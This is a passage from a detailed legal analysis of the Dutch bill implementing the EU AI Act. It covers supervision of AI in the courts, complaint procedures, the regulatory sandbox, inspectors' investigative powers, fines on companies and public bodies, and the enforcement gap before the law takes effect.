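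The bill's arrangement for medical devices is a better model, because the head of the IGJ, not the minister, checks whether the devices comply. But the minister keeps the power to enforce, so the arrangement fails if the health ministry commissions its own diagnostic app, because the minister would have to penalise their own ministry. Making the heads of the RDI and the ILT responsible for both checking compliance and enforcement would solve more of the problem, at least formally.

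The damage is limited, because the government's most sensitive systems, such as those of the police and the immigration service, fall under the AP.

PRO members raised a similar concern about the European Commission, asking whether its supervision of the largest AI models is vulnerable to lobbying and political pressure, since AI rules also come up in negotiations with the United States. The comparison with the RDI is fair because the Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy. Article 70's independence standard applies only to national authorities, and a Dutch law cannot extend it to the Commission.

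### AI in the courts

Judges' use of AI needs supervision, but judges also need protection from the supervisors. If a ministry's inspectors could examine a judge's searches in a legal research tool, or withdraw the tool during a trial, the government could influence a case in which it is a party. The AI Act therefore bars market surveillance from affecting the independence of courts in any way or interfering with their judicial work.

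The government's solution is to keep supervision among judicial officeholders. The procurator general at the Supreme Court holds office for life, like a judge, and despite the title does not lead the public prosecution service. The procurator general would supervise high-risk AI in the district courts, the courts of appeal, the Supreme Court and two specialised administrative courts. The judicial division of the Council of State is outside that system, so its own president would supervise its AI. Both already supervise how judges handle personal data, because the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity.

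Article 2.5 removes most of these supervisors' powers. Chapter 3 does not apply to them, so they cannot enter premises, give orders or impose fines. They also lack the EU powers to have a system withdrawn from the market, assist foreign supervisors or carry out joint investigations with the Commission. They keep the powers in the AI Act that Article 2.5 does not mention, such as access to a system's documentation. They could arguably also demand correction of a risky system under Article 79 of the Act, but a court that refused would face no fine.

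This restraint makes sense for judges but not for the companies that supply them. The bill makes the procurator general responsible for AI systems "of" the courts, while the April letter refers to systems that the courts develop and use. A legal publisher that sells a research tool to the courts would have either a supervisor that cannot fine it or, if "of" is read narrowly, no supervisor at all. A publisher has no judicial independence to protect, so the AP could supervise it as the provider, while the procurator general supervises the judges' use of the tool.

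The draft law seems to designate no supervisor for AI used in private dispute resolution. Point 8(a) of Annex III also covers AI that helps to decide cases in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Article 2.2 divides supervision of point 8(a) only among the listed courts and the procurator general's office, and it gives the AP only point 8(b). An arbitration institute that let software weigh the evidence would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but no designated authority would check whether it did.

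#### The advice of the Council for the Judiciary

The justice minister asked the Council for the Judiciary, the umbrella body of most Dutch courts, for its view. In *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (Raad voor de rechtspraak, 2026), dated 15 July, the Council raises no weighty objections but asks for several clarifications. The most important concerns the AP's role in the courts, because under the explanatory memorandum the procurator general appears to supervise only high-risk systems there, with the AP supervising everything else. The Council thinks the procurator general should also supervise prohibited practices, transparency, AI literacy and any other AI that can influence a judge's work.

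The concern is justified, because if a judge used an ordinary chatbot to summarise a file, the AP might want to examine how, which would mean looking into the preparation of a judgment. The Council asks for a better explanation in the memorandum, but the division comes from Article 2.2 of the bill, so the government would have to amend that article to change it.

The Raad voor de rechtspraak also asks how the procurator general can effectively enforce the law, above all the bans, without the usual instruments. Its two points are connected, because if the government made the procurator general responsible for enforcing the bans but left Article 2.5 as it is, the courts would be the only organisations in the country that could break the bans without risking a fine.

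The Council also advises exempting the procurator general from the joint regulatory sandbox, which Article 2.5 does not do. The procurator general supervises judges and could appear biased if a court later buys a product whose developers the procurator general helped advise in the sandbox.

#### A complaint to the Supreme Court

The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach. Article 8.7 of the bill creates a special complaints procedure for the courts by adding Articles 13o to 13t to the Judiciary Organisation Act. The procedure closely resembles the existing one for complaints about the conduct of judges.

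Suppose a tenant loses a case against a landlord and then learns that the court used an AI tool to analyse the evidence, without the human check that the tool's instructions require. The complaint would go through these steps:

1. The tenant sends the procurator general a signed letter with a name, an address and as clear a description as possible of the breach (Article 13o). The complaint may concern the use of the tool but not the content of the judgment.
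2. The procurator general hears the tenant and the court's board and tells both the result of this first inquiry. The procurator general may refuse to go further if the letter is incomplete, the complaint is clearly unfounded or far too late, the tenant has too little interest in it, or somebody else has already complained about the same breach (Article 13p).
3. Otherwise the procurator general asks the Supreme Court to investigate. The procurator general can also do this without a complaint (Article 13q).
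4. The tenant and the court's board must give the Supreme Court the information it needs. It may hear witnesses and experts, and it may not rely on facts to which either side has had too little chance to respond (Article 13r).
5. The Supreme Court decides in writing, with reasons, whether the court broke the AI Act, and sends the decision to both sides (Article 13s).

If the tenant wins, the Supreme Court has established a breach, but the judgment on the tenancy stands. To change it, the tenant must file an ordinary appeal and argue that the tool affected the outcome. An appeal has a deadline, so a tenant who first waits for the Supreme Court's decision may be too late. The Raad voor de rechtspraak asks the government to explain more clearly which objection belongs in which procedure.

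The Council also finds the phrase "judicial capacity" unclear. The AI Act uses it to shield courts from supervision, while Article 13o uses it to determine what people may complain about. The Council gives the example of software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation and workload. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such software is not high-risk, but it may affect who decides a case. It is uncertain whether the tenant could complain about it.

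Article 13o covers any breach of the AI Act, including the bans and the transparency obligations. A complaint about a court's use of a banned system would therefore go to the procurator general, although Article 2.2 makes the AP the supervisor of that ban. This supports the Council's view that the two roles need a clearer boundary.

The highest judicial bodies would supervise their own use of AI. The Supreme Court would judge complaints about its own AI. A complaint about the procurator general's office would first go to the procurator general, who could decline to pass it on. The procedure does not apply to the Council of State's judicial division, which hears asylum and other appeals. An asylum seeker with a complaint about its AI would have to write to the president of the same court. Some self-supervision is hard to avoid if no one outside the judiciary may interfere, but a judge from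 another court could handle these complaints without any loss of judicial independence.

#### Lawyers ask for similar protection

Lawyers' use of AI does not count as administration of justice under the AI Act, so the AP would supervise it. The Dutch bar association, NOvA, objects in its consultation response that the bill contains no safeguards for lawyers' independence and professional secrecy. The records of an AI tool that drafts court documents may hold what clients told their lawyer in confidence. Lawyers can speak freely to the local dean of the bar, who supervises them and has the same duty of secrecy, but not to the AP. They could therefore lawfully refuse to cooperate with the AP, which would then be unable to supervise them properly.

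NOvA wants the government to consider leaving AI supervision of lawyers entirely to the profession's own supervisors. That would protect secrecy but make supervision less independent of the people supervised, since the dean is a lawyer too. The government has announced a bill for a new independent supervisor of the profession. NOvA also mentions a more modest solution used by the consumer authority ACM, which has independent officers handle any correspondence between lawyers and clients that it comes across. The AP could do the same without a change in the division of tasks.

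### The fundamental-rights authorities

The AI Act's product-safety method works well for technical defects, but discrimination is harder to find this way. According to the overview *Overzicht van grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (2025), the Act's enforcement therefore protects fundamental rights mainly by bringing in authorities that already protect them.

Under Article 77, these authorities may request the documentation on a high-risk system listed in Annex III if they need it for their existing work. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether the system violates fundamental rights, they may ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. They cannot ban a system or fine its maker under the AI Act. The market surveillance authority must inform them of serious incidents and risks that involve fundamental rights.

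The overview gives the example of a student who complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, that anti-cheating software did not recognise her face because of her dark skin. In a future case like hers, the Institute could study the maker's own test results and, if these were inconclusive, ask the AP to have the software tested on different faces.

Under Article 2.4 of the bill, the interior minister keeps the list of these authorities. A body gets the role because of the work it already does, so the minister does not choose the authorities freely. The Netherlands has six for now.

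| Fundamental-rights authority | What it already protects | Also a market surveillance authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | Fundamental rights in general, including equal treatment | No |
| AP | Data protection | Yes |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | Data protection in judicial work | Yes |
| President of the Council of State's judicial division | Data protection in that division's judicial work | Yes |
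| Board of the Central Appeals Tribunal (social security and civil service cases) | Data protection in its judicial work | No, the procurator general supervises its AI |
| Board of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal (economic regulation) | Data protection in its judicial work | No, the procurator general supervises its AI |

Three bodies hold both roles because their data protection work qualifies them for each. Holding both roles is useful to the AP when another supervisor handles the case. For example, if DNB examines a bank's credit model, the AP can request the documents to check the use of personal data. It is of little use when the AP is the market surveillance authority, as it is for most of Annex III, because the AP would be reviewing its own work.

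The Institute for Human Rights is therefore the only authority on the list that can examine the AP's cases from outside. Article 5.3 of the bill requires the fundamental-rights authorities to make agreements with each other and with the supervisors, but only as far as necessary for their tasks. It also lets them exchange information with each other, including personal data, without needing a ministerial regulation.

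The AP's double role complicates that exchange. If the Institute found that a hiring tool discriminated, it could tell the AP as a fellow fundamental-rights authority. The AP has that role because it is the privacy supervisor, but its separate AI staff would have to act against the tool. Article 5.3 does not settle whether the privacy staff may pass the information to the AI staff. The protocol between the Institute and the AP could settle this, and it would be sensible to address the protocol to both departments.

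## What the supervisors may do: advice, investigation, orders and fines

An imaginary software company in Utrecht, with 40 employees and a turnover of €10 million a year, is developing a tool that ranks job applicants. Its first customer will be a staffing group with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. The tool is a high-risk system, so both companies would deal with the AP under the Dutch bill. The AP could advise the developer, approve a test on real applicants, investigate the tool once recruiters use it, order changes and impose fines.

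These powers are in chapters 3 and 4 of the bill. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the amended product laws provide the enforcement powers instead, with the same maximum fines.

### Advice before launch

The developer does not know how much testing for bias the AI Act requires, or how closely a recruiter must check the tool's rankings. It could ask the AP in the regulatory sandbox. A sandbox under the AI Act is mainly an agreement between the supervisor and the developer, rather than a technical test environment. They draw up a plan for a limited period, in which the supervisor helps to identify risks and explains how to meet the requirements.

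Article 4.1 of the Dutch government's bill makes the market surveillance authorities jointly responsible for setting up one sandbox for all sectors. Each authority handles the systems it would supervise after launch, so the hiring tool would go to the AP. According to Van den Bosch's analysis on Conventus Law, the RDI and the AP would coordinate the scheme, which would include a digital portal for applications and general questions.

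The law firm De Clercq writes that organisations will be able to test their AI systems in the sandbox. Article 4.1 does not offer participants any computing power, however. It does not suspend any rules either, so developers must still comply with the AI Act and remain liable for damage to others. Under Article 57 of the Act, the AP may not fine a developer for breaching the Act if the developer keeps to the plan and follows the AP's advice in good faith. The developer also receives a report at the end, which supervisors and certifiers must take into account in its favour, but the report does not certify compliance.

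Sandbox places may be scarce, because Article 4.1(4) lets each supervisor limit the capacity it makes available in a given period and requires it to refuse applications above that limit. The AP might therefore have to turn the developer away while the ILT still had room. The AP's places would probably fill up first, since it supervises most of Annex III. Article 58 of the AI Act requires the EU's detailed rules to ensure that sandboxes keep up with demand, and a low limit would make that difficult. In June, the AFM could not estimate how many financial firms would apply, and it warned that heavy use could require extra staff.

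The minister of economic affairs may regulate the rest, including the selection criteria, the distribution of places and a fee, which may differ between types of participant. Under the AI Act, small and medium-sized companies take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The Utrecht developer would therefore normally pay nothing, but the staffing group might have to pay.

Article 59 of the AI Act allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves certain public interests, such as health or better public services. A commercial hiring tool is unlikely to qualify, but software that assesses benefit claims might. When an applicant wants to use this option, Article 4.1(5) requires the AP to advise the supervisor on whether the application meets the conditions. For benefit claims the AP is also that supervisor, so its privacy staff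 would presumably advise its AI staff, which is one case where the separation between them is useful.

#### Questions about access and safeguards

In the Tweede Kamer's list of questions, members of D66 asked how start-ups and research institutions with little legal expertise would get access. The bill gives them no priority, but Article 62 of the AI Act gives priority to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, that meet the selection criteria. A university research group does not automatically qualify.

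VVD members asked how one sandbox could serve both online businesses and companies that experiment on land, on water and in the air. They also asked where a physical sandbox would be and why the government did not want more than one. If the sandbox consists of advice, its location matters little, because the ILT can advise a boat builder and the AP a software company without a shared site. The number of places for participants matters more than the number of sandboxes, since a second sandbox would help little if the same few specialists had to staff both.

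The VVD also asked whether the government could legally designate the whole country as a sandbox. It could hardly do so in any useful sense under the AI Act, because each participant needs an individual plan and a supervisor who follows the work, and neither removes the Act's requirements.

Members of JA21 asked what safeguards would prevent experiments from endangering fundamental rights, safety or transparency, and who would supervise activities in the sandbox. The bill leaves this mostly to the AI Act. Supervisors keep their ordinary powers over participants, and developers must reduce any significant risk identified. If a developer cannot, the supervisor may suspend the test or end the developer's participation. The AP would therefore both advise and supervise developers, which could make them cautious about admitting problems, even with the protection from fines.

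#### Whether the sandbox has opened

The AP and the RDI started preparing the sandbox well before the bill. In May 2025, members of parliament Kathmann and Koekkoek noted in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Koekkoek* (2025) that the two regulators had already worked out a proposal. PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules* quotes the AP as promising that "the definitive sandbox starts at the latest in August 2026". In June 2026, however, the AFM wrote that the sandbox still had to take shape. The Digital Omnibus has since given member states more time.

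The sandbox in Article 4.1 cannot open until the bill takes effect, because the bill gives the supervisors the task of running it. The AP and the RDI could offer similar advice earlier on their own initiative. But a developer could hardly count on the sandbox's protection from fines, because that depends on a plan agreed with a competent authority.

### Testing on real applicants

After some months the developer wants to test its tool on real job applicants. Article 60 of the AI Act allows this outside a sandbox too, under strict conditions. The developer must submit a test plan to the AP for approval. Applicants must give informed consent and may withdraw without giving a reason. The staffing group must be able to ignore or reverse the tool's rankings. The test may last six months and may be extended once, by up to six more.

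Article 4.2 of the bill lets the AP attach conditions to its approval. The AP could, for example, require a recruiter to read every CV that the tool ranks in the bottom half. Breaking such a condition is an offence for which the AP can impose a fine.

If the AP does not respond within 30 days, the developer may start. The AI Act treats silence as approval unless national law rules this out, and Article 4.2(4) of the bill confirms this by applying the section of the General Administrative Law Act on automatic approvals. Dutch law still allows the AP to add conditions or withdraw the approval within six weeks of announcing it, if this is necessary to prevent serious harm to the public interest. The AP must then compensate the developer for the resulting damage.

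Automatic approval protects companies from a slow supervisor, but the job applicants bear part of the risk. They keep the AI Act's general safeguards, such as consent, but the test may go ahead without anyone at the AP having read the plan. The approval would also lack conditions written for this particular test, such as the one about the recruiter. The minister could reduce the problem by setting standard conditions by regulation, because under general administrative law, standard conditions set by a rule also apply to automatic approvals.

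The risk is greatest at the start, when supervisors have little experience. An authority still learning to read test plans is more likely to miss the 30-day deadline, which is the same for simple and complicated plans.

### Investigating a system in use

The tool is now on the market, and the staffing group uses it for thousands of vacancies. A rejected applicant complains to the AP that the tool ranks women lower than men.

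Like other Dutch supervisors, the AP's inspectors may ask questions, copy business records and visit offices without warning. The AI Act also gives them access to the documentation and to the data the developer used to train and test the tool. They may see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance with the high-risk requirements, and if tests and documents have not given them enough information. The companies must cooperate, but a person whom the AP questions with a view to a fine does not have to make incriminating statements.

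Article 3.10 of the bill lets the developer supply its documentation in Dutch or English. If the tool is also on sale in Germany and the German authority asks for help, the AP's officials can use their Dutch powers on that authority's behalf under Article 3.8.

#### A false identity

Documents may not show how the tool treats people in practice. Under Article 3.3, inspectors may give false or incomplete details about their identity to obtain or access an AI system. SAIG, a vendor that publishes guidance on the AI Act, compares them to mystery shoppers. An inspector could pose as a customer and buy a licence for the tool. The inspector could probably also send the staffing group pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and compare the rankings.

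This power is useful for AI supervision because a company that recognised an inspector could give them a more careful version of its software. It has two main limits. The deception must be necessary for the inspector's task, and it may be used only to obtain or access the system and take related steps. An inspector could not, for example, use the article to take a job at the developer and read its internal email.

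Afterwards the inspector must write a report stating why the deception was necessary, which false details the inspector gave, where and when the investigation took place and what it revealed. The report may identify the inspector by a number instead of a name.

No judge has to approve the deception beforehand, and the bill does not require the inspector to send the report to anyone. The company can challenge the method in court if the AP fines it based on the CVs, but it may never learn of an investigation that finds nothing. This limited oversight seems acceptable when an inspector buys a licence, but less so when the inspector deceives people as well as software, for example by exchanging messages with a recruiter for weeks. A short internal approval procedure would give some control over such cases without warning the company.

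#### Entering a home

The developer's founder keeps the test results on a computer at home. Dutch inspectors normally need the resident's consent to enter a home. Article 3.2 allows them to enter without it, and to bring equipment, for three purposes taken from the EU regulation on market surveillance: obtaining documents and data, carrying out unannounced inspections, and entering premises that a company uses for its business. The AP could not use the article to search the home of an employee who merely has a work laptop.

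The AP first needs authorisation from an examining magistrate, the judge who also decides on searches in criminal investigations. It has to explain why the intrusion is proportionate and why a less drastic method would not work. If the founder would hand over the results on request, the AP should not get authorisation. The judge may hear the public prosecution service before deciding.

Article 3.2 seems to give the right of appeal to the wrong party. If the judge refuses, only the minister of economic affairs can appeal, within 14 days. For orders about online content, the bill gives the same right to the supervisor itself. Read literally, the article would require the AP to persuade the minister to appeal, even when the AP is investigating a supplier of police software, where it must be completely independent. The drafters may have borrowed the wording from a law under which the minister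 is the supervisor. Replacing "Our Minister" with "the market surveillance authority" would solve the problem.

### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

The invented CVs confirm the complaint, and the AP wants the developer to fix the tool. Article 3.5 of the bill lets supervisors take the measures set out in the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation, and requires companies to comply.

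Article 79 of the AI Act sets out the steps for dealing with a system that breaks the Act and endangers fundamental rights. The AP evaluates the system and orders the developer to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers within 15 working days at most. If the developer does too little, the AP can provisionally prohibit the system or restrict its sale in the Netherlands. The AP must also inform the other member states and the Commission. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must act as well. Article 3.5 of the draft law likewise lets the AP act in the Netherlands on a measure taken by another member state, such as Germany.

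Other provisions deal with different situations:

- A developer may have decided wrongly that its tool is not high-risk. The AP can then require it to meet the high-risk requirements (Article 80 of the AI Act).
- A system may comply with every rule and still be dangerous. The AP can require measures in that case too (Article 82).
- The fault may be purely formal, such as a missing CE mark, the sign on a product that it meets EU requirements. The AP first asks for a correction and restricts sales only if the fault persists (Article 83).

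If the developer ignores the order, Article 3.6 of the bill lets the AP use what Dutch law calls *bestuursdwang*. The AP sets a deadline, and if the developer misses it, the AP does the work itself and charges the developer for it. This suits physical dangers, since an inspectorate can seal or remove a machine. It suits software less well, because the AP cannot retrain somebody else's model, and at most it could have someone switch the tool off.

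An order with a penalty payment would probably be more practical. The developer would owe, say, €5,000 for every day the biased tool stayed on sale. The bill does not mention this instrument, but SAIG is right to include it in its list of powers, because under general administrative law an authority that may use *bestuursdwang* may normally impose a penalty payment instead.

The AFM finds no basis in the bill for public warnings, although Loyens & Loeff also list them among the measures. The AFM's reading is better, because the only warning the bill mentions is one that a supervisor can have displayed on a website or in an app, under Article 3.4.

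#### Removing content from the internet

The AP can visit the hiring tool's maker in Utrecht, but a website that turns ordinary photographs of women into fake nude pictures may have an anonymous owner abroad. Article 3.4 lets supervisors issue a special order when an AI system poses a serious risk that no other effective means can remove, and they can address this order to someone other than the offender.

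The AP would first direct an order to whoever can remove the content, restrict access to the site or have a clear warning displayed to visitors. If that person or company does not comply in time, the AP can order an online service provider, such as the site's hosting company, to do everything reasonable to restrict access. An app store could probably receive such an order too. The examining magistrate must authorise both kinds of order in advance, applying the same proportionality test as for entering a home. The recipient gets the magistrate's decision together with the order.

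Article 3.4(3) prohibits any order that leads to blocking or filtering internet traffic. The AP could therefore ask a hosting company to take the site offline, but it could not make Dutch internet providers block access to it. If the host is outside the EU and does not respond, the site stays available.

This seriously weakens the fight against such websites, because their owners can easily choose an uncooperative host. But a crude block can make unrelated sites on the same server unreachable, and blocking gives the government a tool that it could later use for other content. The restriction is defensible in a law about product supervision, but the government should not suggest that Article 3.4 enables the AP to remove every banned app from the Dutch internet.

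### How high the fines can be

The AP can impose both an order and a fine on the developer, because an order is meant to end a breach and a fine to punish it. For the maximum fines, Article 3.7 of the bill refers to Article 99 of the AI Act. The Act sets three levels, each with a fixed amount and a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The maximum is the higher of the two for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

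| Breach | Amounts in Article 99 | Staffing group (€2 billion turnover) | Developer (€10 million turnover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
| Most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority or certifier | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |

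The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small company it is whichever is lower. The maximum is therefore 7% of turnover for both companies, which is €140 million for the staffing group and €700,000 for the developer, a small company.

The rule reverses for small companies because the fixed amounts could otherwise ruin them. Under the ordinary rule, the developer could face a fine of €35 million, three and a half times its annual turnover. For the staffing group, the fixed amount only sets a minimum for the ceiling, and the percentage keeps the possible fine large enough to matter. A company that outgrows the size limits normally keeps the lower ceiling until it has exceeded them for two financial years in a row. A small subsidiary of a large group generally does not get the lower ceiling, because the EU's definition of a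 small company also takes linked companies into account.

If the tool also tried to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, both companies could face the highest level of fine, since the ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces as well as schools. Without that feature, the middle level would apply. The developer could be fined for selling a biased tool without proper testing, and the staffing group could be fined if, for instance, it let the tool reject people without human oversight.

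These amounts are maximums, and the AP can impose much lower fines. Under Article 3.7(6), it must consider the factors in Article 99(7), such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the company acted deliberately and what it did to limit the damage. The developer may have more to fear from an order to withdraw its only product than from the fine, because the order could cost it more than €300,000.

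#### Breaches that the bill adds

Article 99(4) of the AI Act lists the duties whose breach carries the middle level of fines, but it omits many others. Article 3.7(2) of the bill adds some of these and sets the same maximum fine for them.

| Added duty | Articles of the AI Act | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information along the supply chain | 25(2) and (4) | The developer has no written agreement with the supplier of an important component |
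| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | 27 | A bank starts scoring loan applicants without an assessment |
| Registering certain systems | 49(2) and (4) | The developer decides that its tool is not high-risk and does not register it |
| Obtaining consent and reporting problems in real-world tests | 60(7) and (8), 61 | The developer tests the tool on applicants who have not agreed |
| Reporting serious incidents | 73 | The developer discovers serious discrimination and keeps quiet |
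| Cooperating and correcting every copy sold in the EU | 79, 80 and 82 | The developer repairs the tool only for the customer that complained |
| Explaining decisions | 86 | The staffing group refuses to tell a rejected applicant what part the tool played |

The same ceiling applies to companies that disobey an order, break the conditions of a test, fail to keep their documentation available or do not cooperate with a supervisor under the market surveillance regulation. Article 3.7(3) contains a separate list for the organisations that certify AI systems.

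Most of the duties in these lists come from EU law. The AI Act also requires member states to provide effective penalties for breaches of its rules, so a law that let a developer hide a serious incident without risking a fine would have been hard to defend. But Article 99 sets no ceiling for the added duties, so the government chose one, applying the middle level to all of them. In theory, the staffing group could face a fine of up to €60 million for not explaining one decision. The AP would have to keep any actual fine proportionate, but a lower ceiling for lesser duties would have given companies a better idea of what to expect.

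Article 3.7 does not cover AI literacy. Under Article 3.6 the AP could order the staffing group to train its recruiters and attach a penalty payment, but it could not fine the group for its past failure to train them. The omission is reasonable, because the AI Act did not require a specific fine for this duty and "sufficient" literacy is hard to measure. Because the Omnibus weakened the duty, the AP would have little left to enforce even with an order.

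#### Fines for public bodies

A municipality that used the hiring tool would have the same duties as the staffing group, but it is less certain whether the AP could fine the municipality. Article 99(8) of the AI Act requires each member state to set rules on how far supervisors may fine public bodies, and the bill contains none.

On a plain reading, the AP could fine the municipality, because Article 3.7 makes no exception for public bodies. But the Dutch law implementing the GDPR explicitly allows the AP to fine public bodies, and the AP has used that power against the tax administration, among others. A municipality could argue that the legislature would have included a similar sentence in the AI bill if it had wanted the same result. The AI Act requires a rule on this, so an explanation outside the text of the law would be a weak substitute.

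The maximum fine based on a percentage of turnover applies only to undertakings, which in EU law means organisations engaged in economic activity. A municipality selecting its own civil servants is unlikely to count as one, so the fixed maximum would presumably apply, which is €15 million for most breaches.

Opinions differ on whether fining public bodies makes sense. The fines come out of public money, and residents may get poorer services as a result. When a minister fines a central government agency, the money mainly moves from one part of the national budget to another. An order to stop using a system is usually more effective. Still, a public fine attracts attention, and exempting public bodies would look odd in a law that covers the assessment of benefit claims and asylum applications. The government should include in Article 3.7 a clear power to fine public bodies and a maximum fine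 that does not depend on turnover.

### Whether the bill adds nothing of its own

The government wanted to add nothing beyond what the AI Act requires, and according to Loyens & Loeff the explanatory memorandum describes this as a deliberate choice. By contrast, ICTRecht's *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities* calls the powers "robust enforcement instruments" and discusses them under the heading "New Teeth for Supervisory Authorities".

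Both descriptions are largely correct, because most of the strong powers come from the EU. The market surveillance regulation of 2019, which the AI Act applies to AI systems, requires member states to let supervisors buy products under a false identity, enter business premises and, when nothing else works, have online content removed. The Netherlands has already implemented that regulation for other products through a separate law, which the government sent to the Tweede Kamer as a bill in the 2021–2022 parliamentary year. The enforcement chapter therefore looks more drastic to a software company than to a toy importer, which has faced similar powers for years.

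In several places the government chose the option that demands least of companies. Developers may supply documents in English, a test counts as approved if the supervisor doesn't respond, and the bill contains no fine for neglecting AI literacy. Supervisors also may not block internet traffic, which keeps their powers narrow. But doing only what the AI Act requires can also limit the help companies get. The Act requires at least one sandbox, and the Netherlands plans exactly one, in which every supervisor may limit the number of places. VVD members, who want AI development to go faster, therefore asked for more.

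Elsewhere the bill does use the freedom that EU law leaves. For example, it sets all the added fines at the middle level and lets the AP attach conditions to a test. Neither choice creates a new duty for every company, so they do not contradict the government's aim, but they can make a breach more expensive.

Cost recovery is harder to reconcile with that aim. Article 3.9 lets supervisors charge companies for costs connected with the use of their powers. Under the market surveillance regulation, member states may choose whether to introduce such charges, but the regulation provides for them only where a product breaks the rules. Article 3.9 has no such restriction. If the invented CVs had shown that the tool treated men and women equally, the article's wording would still have allowed the AP to charge the developer for the investigation. The bill also allows charges for work on real-world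 tests, with no exemption for small companies.

The minister has yet to set the amounts by regulation and could limit the charges to companies that have broken the law. Putting that limit in Article 3.9 itself would be safer, because a later minister could not remove it without parliament. The regulation should also keep banks and insurers from paying twice for the same investigation, once through the levies that finance the AFM and DNB and once through a separate invoice.

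## Duties in force before the supervisors have powers

Since 2 August 2026, a Dutch web shop has had to tell customers when they are chatting with a machine. If it doesn't, no Dutch authority can use the AI Act to fine it or order it to comply. This enforcement gap exists because the supervisors get those powers only when the bill becomes law.

The gap between duties and powers opened on 2 February 2025, when the Act's first bans took effect. Every member state had this gap for six months, because the Act's rules on authorities and penalties only started to apply on 2 August 2025. Member states had to have their authorities in place by that date. The AP and the RDI delivered their final advice almost nine months before the deadline, and the government published the draft law more than eight months after it.

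### Why the government accepted a late law

In the April letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), Aerdts writes that the cabinet chose to design the supervision carefully, considering how the supervisors would work in practice. It accepted that the law would therefore probably take effect later than the AI Act prescribes. Aerdts adds that the EU was already likely to postpone some of the Act's dates.

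Some care was justified, because a system in which ten bodies apply one law can easily go wrong. But care does not explain the whole delay, and the fall of the government in June 2025 presumably added to it. Aerdts also does not discuss an obvious alternative, a short law that gave the AP power over the bans and left the high-risk systems for later. The expected postponement was a good reason to take more time over high-risk systems, but not over the bans, which already applied.

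Several parties objected in the Tweede Kamer's list of questions. PRO members regretted the delay and saw a pattern of late digital legislation. They asked what it meant to "accept" the consequence, what the disadvantages were and how the government would manage the interim period. The CDA asked how companies and citizens would have legal certainty while the Act applied but the powers did not yet exist. JA21 asked which powers supervisors could use in the meantime and how the government would prevent inadequate enforcement.

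The CDA was concerned about companies that want to comply but need somebody to explain the rules, which supervisors can do by publishing guidance without any new powers. JA21 was concerned about companies that will not comply unless somebody can make them, and asked what powers the supervisors have. According to Aerdts's account of the procedure, they have none under the AI Act until the Dutch law takes effect.

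#### The risk of infringement proceedings

PRO members asked whether the Netherlands could expect to be reprimanded. The VVD asked about infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission takes a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. A state that has not designated its authorities breaches Article 70, so the Commission has grounds for a case.

An infringement case against the Netherlands would start with a formal letter, followed by a reasoned opinion and, if the state still did not comply, a judgment. The Court can impose a financial penalty in a first judgment when a state has failed to report how it has turned a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would normally have to win a first judgment and then, if the Netherlands did not comply, return to the Court to seek a penalty. The Dutch law will probably be in force long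 before a second case.

The VVD also asked whether other member states were late, and some clearly expected to be. In comments that the Council of the European Union collected in early March 2026, during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, Ireland asked the other states to consider a German suggestion to give states either more time to decide on their supervisors or a standstill period before any infringement proceedings.

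The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union included neither in the recitals of the final Omnibus, but they did give the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. The Netherlands therefore helped cause the postponement that now makes its own delay less harmful. Because several states are late, a case against the Netherlands alone seems unlikely, but that does not make its position any more lawful.

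### What other laws can do in the meantime

AI was subject to plenty of law before the AI Act, and the April letter lists some of the powers that supervisors already have.

| Law | Who can act now | What they could stop | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | AP | A hiring tool that uses applicants' data unlawfully | Systems that use no personal data |
| Consumer law | ACM | A shop that misleads customers with an algorithm | Organisations that sell nothing to consumers |
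| Product law | NVWA, NLA, ILT, RDI and IGJ | Diagnostic software that endangers patients | Software outside regulated products |
| Financial law | AFM and DNB | A lender that manipulates its customers | Companies outside the financial sector |
| Civil law | The courts | Any unlawful conduct that harms the claimant | Cases that nobody brings |

These laws often lead to the same result as the AI Act, but less directly. The ACM can act against the web shop's chatbot if it misleads customers in a way that is likely to affect what they buy. Under the AI Act, it would be enough that the shop had not told customers the chatbot was a machine. In finance, the AFM can rely on rules about careful service, product design and honest information, which already prohibit much of what the AI Act's ban on manipulation covers.

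The civil courts can apply the AI Act itself. Under Dutch law, breaking a statutory duty is a wrongful act if the duty is meant to protect the interest the claimant is defending. A victim can claim damages or ask the court to order the offender to stop, with a penalty for each day of delay. In urgent cases, a judge can decide within weeks. Interest groups can bring collective claims, and competitors may be able to sue as well. In *Muñoz* (2002), a case about grape labelling, the Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce an EU regulation against a competitor in a civil court.

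The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union state explicitly that the Omnibus's new bans on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material leave people's remedies under national law intact. New EU product liability rules should also help, because they treat software as a product and allow judges to order a company to disclose evidence. Member states must apply these rules to products sold after 9 December 2026.

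Still, a claimant has to know about the breach, pay a lawyer and prove the case without the access to the system that an inspector would have. A rejected job applicant can rarely tell that software caused the rejection.

#### A banned practice that uses personal data

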